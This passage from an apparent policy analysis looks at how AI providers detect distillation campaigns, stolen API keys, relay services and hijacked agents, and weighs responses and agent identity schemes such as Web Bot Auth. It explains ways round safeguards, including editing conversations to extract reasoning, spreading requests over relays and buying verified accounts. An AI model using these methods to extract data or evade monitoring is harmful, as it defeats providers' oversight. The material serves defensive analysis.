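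OpenAI could find these users because their prompts had an unusual purpose. A campaign that collects ordinary answers to coding questions, at four prompts per account, would be much harder to find. Even in this case, OpenAI took about four weeks from the earliest activity to full disruption. It attributes a "core cluster" of accounts to people working for Moonshot, but it isn't sure that all the accounts belonged to one campaign.

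### The detections that US agencies recommend

In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory on large-scale distillation by Chinese AI companies. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They asked providers to look for anomalous prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour. According to SecureWorld, the signs listed in the advisory include similar registration details and frequent switching between models.

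Almost all of these signs also appear in legitimate agent traffic.

| Sign of distillation | Harmless account with the same sign |
|---|---|
| Very heavy use compared with the price of a subscription | A developer who runs a coding agent all day |
| Maximum use as soon as an account opens | A company that moves a finished agent from another provider |
| The throughput of a large business | A small business with many subagents |
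| Frequent switching between models | A harness that picks a cheap model for easy steps |
| Thousands to millions of queries on one topic | The script that summarises 4,000 reviews a night |
| Similar registration and payment details | Employees whose company pays for separate accounts |

Comparing an account's use with its subscription price makes sense for flat-fee plans. SecureWorld reports that distillers pool premium subscriptions, and StepFun is said to spread its work across employees' accounts. The comparison reveals little about an API account billed per token, because the bill rises with use.

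The signs are more useful in combination. A new account that immediately reaches its limit probably belongs to a customer with a finished product. If 200 such accounts opened in the same week, with similar payment details and almost identical tasks, the provider would have good reason to investigate. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) says that volume alone can't establish abuse, and recommends correlating identities, infrastructure and access routes. Neither the agencies' summary of their recommendations nor these two articles give an error rate for any of the signs.

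The agencies also want providers, cloud platforms and resellers to share what they find. The advisory says that distillers spread requests over several companies and automatically change routes when one blocks access. A campaign with 5,000 accounts might have only a few hundred at each company, too few for any one company to notice. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other AI developers and cloud providers. But SecureWorld notes that the advisory doesn't say who should organise wider sharing between competitors, or what legal protection they would have.

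The advisory also recommends subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, which makes the data less useful for training. Any legitimate customer the detector had wrongly linked to a campaign would also receive altered answers, and SecureWorld says the agencies advise against telling suspected distillers about the change.

### What detection achieved and what other changes achieved

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) says early evidence suggests that new methods have reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that this figure counts the reasoning tokens that distillers extracted, and links the fall to restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning. The figure therefore doesn't measure how well Anthropic finds groups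 of accounts.

*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes three layers of defence: Anthropic changed its API to restrict access to reasoning, added a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, and made repeated attempts more expensive. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack. Anthropic hasn't published how much each measure, including the bans, contributed to the reduction.

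The classifier's reported false positive rate is below 0.1%, which 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) explains as the share of legitimate requests wrongly blocked. An agent sends many requests, so the chance that at least one is blocked is higher. If the rate were exactly 0.1% and errors were independent, about 14% of 150-request runs would have at least one request blocked. The true figure is probably lower, because 0.1% is an upper limit and errors are likely to cluster in certain kinds of work. Anthropic has published neither the classifier's recall nor the false positive rate of its account bans.

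OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, released in November, treats protecting individual requests and disrupting coordinated campaigns as separate tasks. For individual requests, 日本時事新聞 reports that attacks on the reasoning behind earlier answers succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original defences and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones. The attackers were AI models that adapted their methods but saw only what an outside user would see. Since OpenAI changed the model and the defences together, the tests don't show how much each contributed to the drop.

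OpenAI disrupts campaigns by looking for connections between accounts and banning whole networks together. It bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and the number rose sharply over the summer. The count is hard to interpret because it could rise if detection improved, abuse increased, or the same operators kept opening new accounts.

| Measure | Type of defence | Published result | Missing figure |
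|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's account bans | Detection | Tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours | Recall and false positive rate |
| Anthropic's classifier | Detection in individual requests | False positive rate below 0.1% | Recall |
| All of Anthropic's new defences | Detection and API changes | 90–99% less data harvested | Share due to each defence |
| OpenAI's bans of account networks | Detection | Thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week | Recall and false positive rate |
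| OpenAI's newer model and request defences | Mostly model and API changes | Successful attacks down from 54.0% to 0.2% in its own tests | Effect on real campaigns |

Users' complaints can't fill the gap in the figures for bans. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) collected social media posts about a wave of OpenAI bans on 8 November. The owners of many affected accounts had reportedly shared or resold access, but some users said theirs were only for personal use. OpenAI hadn't confirmed the wave, and nobody could verify the users' claims.

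According to the same article, OpenAI began in early November to limit how many paid accounts could use one device or payment card. Such limits make a large network more expensive to run. They also encourage operators to use a separate card for each account, which would remove the strongest link in the worked example above.

The rest of a model's output is still useful to distillers when its reasoning is protected. 许 reports an evaluation by Anthropic in which a model trained on full reasoning records from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on a coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. OpenAI found a similar advantage for full reasoning on two cybersecurity tests when the trained models could reason at length, but on one of the tests the model trained on summaries did better with a small reasoning budget. Providers therefore still need to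 find groups of accounts that collect ordinary answers, and the 90–99% figure doesn't cover that task.

Providers may also be reluctant to look for abuse spread across many accounts. Anthropic says its defences cost it meaningful revenue because it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

### What China's government and the sceptics say

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US accusations the day after the advisory appeared. According to eSecurity Planet, the ministry says the accusations lack factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique. The American agencies and companies agree that distillation is legitimate in itself, so the dispute is mainly about whether the Chinese developers obtained the outputs in a prohibited way. Johnson asked Moonshot to comment on OpenAI's accusation and reports receiving no reply.

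The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for naming Moonshot, and OpenAI declined to share more for security reasons. SecureWorld observes that the advisory infers the Chinese government's awareness without presenting direct evidence. Some of the advisory's details are also doubtful. It says DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until September 2025.

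Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, calls the quantity of data a crude measure of what the campaigns achieved, because training on a stronger model's outputs sometimes makes the student model worse. It still considers the amount at issue large enough to improve a model meaningfully. A detector therefore can't reliably judge the harm a group does by its total volume, since a small set of well-chosen exchanges could be more valuable than millions of repetitive ones.

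LawAI, which publishes legal research on AI, doubts that distillation as the companies describe it would count as theft of trade secrets under current US law. It considers false identities and misrepresented credentials the more serious legal question. Evidence that 300 accounts used invented names and the same payment card could therefore matter more legally than evidence that they all asked similar questions. Such evidence is also more useful for detecting abuse, because legitimate users of the same agent often ask similar questions but rarely need false names.

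### Relay services

Relay services make it harder to work out which accounts belong together, because one account can carry requests from many unrelated people. Anthropic found one network that controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned one account, a new one took its place. The joint advisory calls such services "transfer stations" and says that Chinese developers use them to get around regional restrictions.

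Suppose a relay spreads a distiller's 100,000 requests evenly over 20,000 accounts, and each account also carries 95 requests from other people. Only five of each account's 100 requests then come from the distiller, so comparing whole accounts might reveal the relay but almost nothing about the distiller. The provider has to group the requests first, by matching prompts across all its accounts. It can then find the 100,000 similar requests and look at which accounts sent them. This requires keeping hashes of prompts, which some customers' agreements may forbid.

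A resold key is expected to show round-the-clock activity and an unusual mix of subjects. These signs are weak evidence of a relay, because a company gateway or an open reseller such as OpenRouter can produce them too.

A conversation that moves between accounts is a more specific sign. One account's request would begin with the same long context, including the model's earlier answers, that another account had just built up. Wang and colleagues' method of hashing blocks of a prompt could detect this if the provider applied it across accounts. However, a business that splits its traffic between two accounts would look the same, and a relay has a reason to keep each conversation on one account if moving it would lose the discount for cached input. Nobody has published a test of this signal.

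A relay's users may not all be distillers. Some may be developers who wanted a lower price, and some of the accounts may belong to people whose keys the relay has stolen. If an account behaved normally for a year and then suddenly joined a group, theft is the more likely explanation, and the provider should contact the owner. If it has belonged to the group since its first day, somebody probably opened it for the relay.

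Approval records can settle some cases that behaviour can't. 日本時事新聞 reports that under terms that took effect on 20 November 2026, OpenAI requires companies that resell direct access to its models to be reviewed and approved. Companies that only build the models into their own applications don't need approval. OpenAI can check whether a suspected relay is an approved reseller, although approval doesn't show what each of the reseller's customers is doing.

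## Responding to alerts and letting legitimate agents identify themselves

Most alerts about account misuse are false, even when the detector is good, so the people who handle them need some responses that do little harm if the account was not misused.

### Matching the response to the evidence

| Response | Evidence that justifies it | Cost to an innocent customer |
|---|---|---|
| Record the alert | One weak sign, such as a new TLS fingerprint | None |
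| Ask the owner | A clear change that could easily be harmless, such as a first coding agent | A few minutes |
| Cap spending | Spending far above normal and no answer yet from the owner | Work stops if a genuine job reaches the cap |
| Slow requests | A sudden volume that could exhaust the budget | Jobs finish late, and some fail |
| Require a fresh login | Signs that somebody else is using a person's session | A minute for a person, a failed job for an unattended script |
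| Replace the key | A published key, or requests missing from the gateway's log | Every program with the old key fails until somebody updates it |
| Suspend the account | Several independent signs of deliberate abuse, or a theft too fast for anything milder | All work stops, perhaps for days |

The question to the owner should go to a contact the thief can't reach, such as an administrator's email address that has been on file for months. If it goes to an address that somebody changed yesterday, the thief may answer it.

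A cap doesn't have to stop work. Lu and colleagues describe how Cloudflare's gateway can give each user a separate budget and, when the budget runs out, either block further requests or send them to a cheaper model. The review script would probably work well enough on a cheaper model overnight, though a coding agent might not.

The response also has to suit the type of abuse. Replacing a key cuts off a thief, but it doesn't stop a hijacked agent, which will keep following the attacker's instructions with the new key. The owner has to shut down the agent and remove the planted text. Suspending one account in a coordinated network achieves little. Anthropic found that new accounts replaced the banned ones.

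### Suspending or asking: a worked comparison

Suppose an alert has a 7% chance of being a real theft, which was the precision in the earlier example with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The owner takes four hours to answer a question, and contacting them costs $5. A wrongful suspension costs an innocent customer $2,000 in lost work. If p is the chance of theft:

expected cost of asking = $5 + p × thief's spending per hour × 4

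expected cost of suspending = $5 + (1 − p) × $2,000

The provider could also ask the owner and allow only $200 of further spending until they answer. I assume one innocent customer in five would reach this cap and lose the full $2,000. The fast thief below spends $150 a minute, the rate reported by the owner of the abandoned Gemini prototype.

| Response | Slow thief ($100 an hour) | Fast thief ($9,000 an hour) |
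|---|---|---|
| Ask and wait | $33 | $2,525 |
| Ask, with a $200 cap | $391 | $391 |
| Suspend, then ask | $1,865 | $1,865 |

Asking is by far the cheapest response to slow spending, and suspension becomes cheaper than asking only if the chance of theft is above 83%. With the fast thief, suspension becomes cheaper than asking at about 5%, but a cap is better still. The provider has to enforce the cap as requests arrive, because a five-minute delay would add about $50 to the expected cost with the fast thief.

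These results depend heavily on the loss an interruption causes, which was close to zero for the abandoned prototype. The comparison also adds up losses regardless of who bears them. A provider that refunds stolen usage but doesn't pay for interrupted work has a reason to suspend too readily.

### Responses that the customer can't see

Lee and Elmore warn that if a website always blocks bots in the same way, the bots' developers can work out how its defences operate by probing them. They suggest, among other remedies, choosing at random between blocking, challenging and allowing suspicious traffic. This would work badly for a model API, because an honest agent relies on consistent error codes to decide whether to wait, retry or stop. The queue they also suggest for legitimate automated traffic would be easier to apply to a model API.

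Anthropic tried an invisible response in June 2026, when its new model Claude Fable 5 silently downgraded some requests about developing frontier language models. After a backlash, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would visibly fall back to an older model and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that visible safeguards take longer to build because they have to withstand probing, while invisible ones could be narrower and cause very few false positives. It called its choice of invisible safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

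Visible responses also help the provider find its mistakes. Customers who don't know about a restriction can't appeal against it, so the provider doesn't get the complaints that would reveal wrongful restrictions. Without those complaints, a claim of "very few false positives" is hard to check.

### Charges for refused requests and broken integrations

Some of Anthropic's defences against distillation also impose costs on customers who have nothing to do with it.

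One cost is Anthropic's charge for some requests that Claude refuses before producing any output. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the charge applies to three categories: requests that could enable biological harm, requests that could help to develop competing AI models, and requests for the model's internal reasoning. Such refusals are free in some other categories, including cybersecurity. Anthropic says it charges to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards, and that it chose these three categories because it had measured low volumes of false positives in them as of September 2026. It also acknowledges that harmless life-sciences and machine-learning work can trigger refusals.

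The reasoning category is easy to trigger by accident, because developers often ask a model to fill in a "reasoning" field or a scratchpad before it answers. Anthropic lists both among the common causes. This category has no recommended fallback model, so retrying the same request isn't much use and the developer has to change the prompt. A refused request still counts against the customer's rate limits, and the customer pays for its input, which can be large for an agent. The median step in the coding sessions described earlier resent about 119,000 cached tokens.

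Defences can also force customers to rewrite their software. Claude's reasoning comes back to API customers as encrypted "thinking blocks", which they return with the next request. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a user could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the conversation before a block, and that distillers commonly edited conversations this way. The API now returns an error if the system prompt, tools or earlier messages have changed since Claude produced the block.

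Legitimate harnesses also edit earlier messages. They summarise old parts of a long conversation, insert reminders and change the available tools. Anthropic expects summarising to be the most common reason customers have to change their software, and offers its own summarising feature as a replacement. Customers can also have the API drop the affected thinking blocks, but Claude then works without its earlier reasoning and may use significantly more output tokens. Deleting personal data from a conversation also becomes more awkward, because Anthropic advises customers to delete every thinking block after the first place the data appeared.

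The check first applied to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the highest concentration of distillation among new accounts. For Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, it covers every API account. The check doesn't rely on guessing which customers are distillers, so it can't single out an innocent one, but every customer whose harness edits earlier messages has to adapt.

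### Disputes over third-party harnesses

Claude subscribers pay a flat monthly price, whereas API customers pay for each token. In January 2026, Anthropic blocked third-party harnesses that used subscribers' logins to reach Claude at the flat price. VentureBeat reports that tools such as OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, sent headers that made them look like Claude Code.

Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, said that unauthorised harnesses caused bugs and usage patterns that the company couldn't diagnose, and that users then blamed the model. Developers suspected that the real reason was cost. One calculated that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 of tokens at API prices, while the most expensive subscription was $200. Both explanations could be true, and Anthropic was later more explicit about the second. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools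 like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* reports that Anthropic cited unsustainable demand when it stopped subscriptions from covering such tools on 5 April. Subscribers could buy extra usage or switch to an API key, and those affected received a one-time credit worth a month's subscription.

Users complained about both the rule and the way Anthropic enforced it. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the January block "very customer hostile". *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a timeline on a personal blog, quotes him later accusing Anthropic of trying to force developers to use Claude Code. According to the timeline, the explicit ban on using subscription logins in other tools came in new terms published in mid-February, about a month after the block. Another developer thought Anthropic had been gentle, since most people saw only a polite message.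 But Anthropic's abuse filters had also banned some accounts automatically. Shihipar acknowledged that this was a mistake and said the company was reversing the bans.

Google had a similar dispute in February, when it restricted paying subscribers who used its models through OpenClaw, a third-party agent. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, one user argued that the terms didn't explicitly prohibit this and compared it to reading Gmail in another company's email program. Google later announced in the thread that it was automatically lifting the bans on all affected accounts. In *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)*, another user asked Google to limit the rate of requests when an agent's use spiked and to provide an approved way to use such tools.

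That request seems reasonable. The providers had a good case for charging heavy agent use differently, but the users were mostly identifiable customers doing ordinary work on their own accounts. A clear error message or a rate limit would have enforced the rule without locking anyone out. The disputes also had a commercial cost. After Anthropic's block, OpenCode's creator arranged with OpenAI to let subscribers to OpenAI's coding agent use their subscriptions in OpenCode.

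### What identity can settle in advance

If a client can prove which agent it is and who is responsible for it, the detector has less to infer from behaviour.

A separate key for each agent and task already does part of this, and short-lived credentials limit the damage from a leak. A credential that expires after an hour is useless by the time it appears in a criminal's data dump several months later. Short lifetimes help less against someone who finds the credential within minutes, and they don't help if malware on the owner's machine can keep requesting new ones.

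A gateway can also attach a verified person's identity to each request. According to Lu and colleagues, this lets the logistics company Flexport apply the access rules it already has for employees. A person's name on an agent's request shows who is responsible for it, but not that they approved each step.

Finally, the owner can declare what an agent is supposed to do. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a draft circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, proposes a machine-readable card on which an agent's operator states its identity, purpose, expected request rate and cryptographic keys. A company could add a list of permitted tools. If the summariser may only read tickets and write summaries, its harness can refuse an attempt to send email without anyone having to decide whether the attempt was statistically unusual. However, the company has to update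 the list whenever the job changes, and people will be tempted to allow everything to save time.

### How Web Bot Auth signs a request

Web Bot Auth is a proposed way for automated clients to identify themselves to websites. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) specifies how it works. A client's operator signs requests with a cryptographic key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key.

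1. The operator publishes the public key at a web address it controls, normally in a standard location on its own domain.
2. For each request, the agent lists the parts that the signature will cover. These must include the destination (at least the site's name) and the address where the public key is published.
3. The agent adds the times when the signature was created and will expire, an identifier for the key, and the label "web-bot-auth". It signs all of this with the private key.
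4. It sends the request with three extra headers, which contain the signature, the list of what it covers, and the public key's address.
5. The server fetches the public key from that address, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature.
6. If the signature is valid, the server can link the request to that address and then allow, limit or block it under its own rules.

Web Bot Auth is a draft that applies HTTP Message Signatures, a published IETF specification for signing web requests, to automated clients. An IETF working group has adopted the draft. The current version, Meunier and Major's first since the adoption, is dated 1 September 2026 and expires on 5 March 2027. They intend it to become a standard, but it may still change.

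Meunier and Major designed the method for websites and agents that have no existing relationship. It would help model APIs less, because their customers already have accounts and keys. The main gain is that the private key, unlike an API key, is never sent with the request, so a thief couldn't use a leaked request log to sign new requests. Signatures can also pass through a gateway, so a provider that now sees thirty developers under one credential could recognise their agents separately, as long as the gateway left the signed parts unchanged.

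### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key that matches the published public key signed the listed parts of the request. It doesn't prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request, as Meunier and Major state. It also doesn't show whether a model is choosing the client's actions, the question Proof-of-Agentness tried to address.

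If the signature covers only the site's name, anyone who obtains a signed request can attach its signature to a different request to that site until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Web Bot Auth doesn't require the signature to cover the body of the request, because most automated web traffic only fetches pages, but on a model API the body contains the prompt. A provider that adopted Web Bot Auth should therefore also require agents to sign a hash of the body, and should reject repeated signatures.

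Anyone who steals the private key can produce valid signatures, and the protocol has no way to revoke a key immediately. The operator can remove the key from the published list, but servers may keep accepting it until their stored copies of the list expire, which takes up to a day in Meunier and Major's example. A model provider can disable an ordinary API key much faster, so replacing API keys entirely with signatures would be unwise.

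A hijacked agent also signs correctly, because its software and private key haven't changed. An abusive operator can sign every request honestly and set up a new address if servers block the old one. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they want to help servers recognise honest clients.

Meunier and Major warn against inferring from a missing signature that the sender is automated, human or trying to hide.

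### Can identity replace monitoring?

If an honest customer is willing to declare that they are running an agent, in a form the provider can check, the provider has little reason to estimate this from pauses and tool calls. A declaration would also help unusual agents, which a classifier trained on popular harnesses may misclassify.

The opposing argument is that identity without monitoring fails as soon as somebody steals a credential. The thief who used METR's credits had a valid key, and a signature made with a stolen private key would have looked just as valid. Cloudflare's own approach requires monitoring too. Lee and Elmore define a "verified" bot as one that declares itself honestly and doesn't abuse the trust it has earned, and Cloudflare withdraws the status from bots that misbehave. Lu and colleagues likewise treat a verified identity and a picture of normal behaviour as two parts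 of the same defence.

The second position is more convincing for stolen credentials and hijacked agents, because an attacker who controls either one also gets the identity attached to it. For honest clients, identity can largely replace guessing whether the client is a person, a script or an agent.

### Checking who opens an account

Some providers also check who is behind an account. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks the company is introducing for certain uses. An individual needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone acting for an organisation must also supply its legal name, address and registration number. A contractor, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on them and can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal.

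Identity checks can give legitimate users more access as well as keep abusers out. Anthropic runs a verification programme for security professionals, such as malware analysts, whose work its classifiers block. Their requests may look much like an attacker's, so telling the two apart can require evidence of who they are.

Identity checks raise a privacy concern because leaked passport scans and facial data are much harder to replace than a leaked API key. Techzine reported in June 2026 that some jurisdictions treat the facial data as biometric, and that it was unclear what would happen to consumers who refused the check. The rules also exclude some honest people. Anthropic doesn't accept digital IDs, temporary paper IDs or expired documents, so someone waiting for a new passport may not get access until it arrives. An agent also shouldn't identify its user to every website it visits. Meunier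 and Major advise operators to tie signing keys to a role or company, because a key tied to a person could be used to track them.

Didit, which sells identity verification, concedes that determined abusers can get round the checks by recruiting other people to pass them or buying accounts that have already passed. RoboRhythms' *Anthropic Claude ID Verification Just Went Live* reports, citing the South China Morning Post, that sales of verified accounts rose on Chinese forums within 48 hours of the launch, though this is second-hand. Didit argues that the checks still raise the price of each fraudulent account and make networks easier to trace. If a verified account cost $20, for example, the 24,000 accounts in the campaigns that Anthropic described would cost $480,000. That might ruin a small reseller, but a company training a frontier model could probably afford it.
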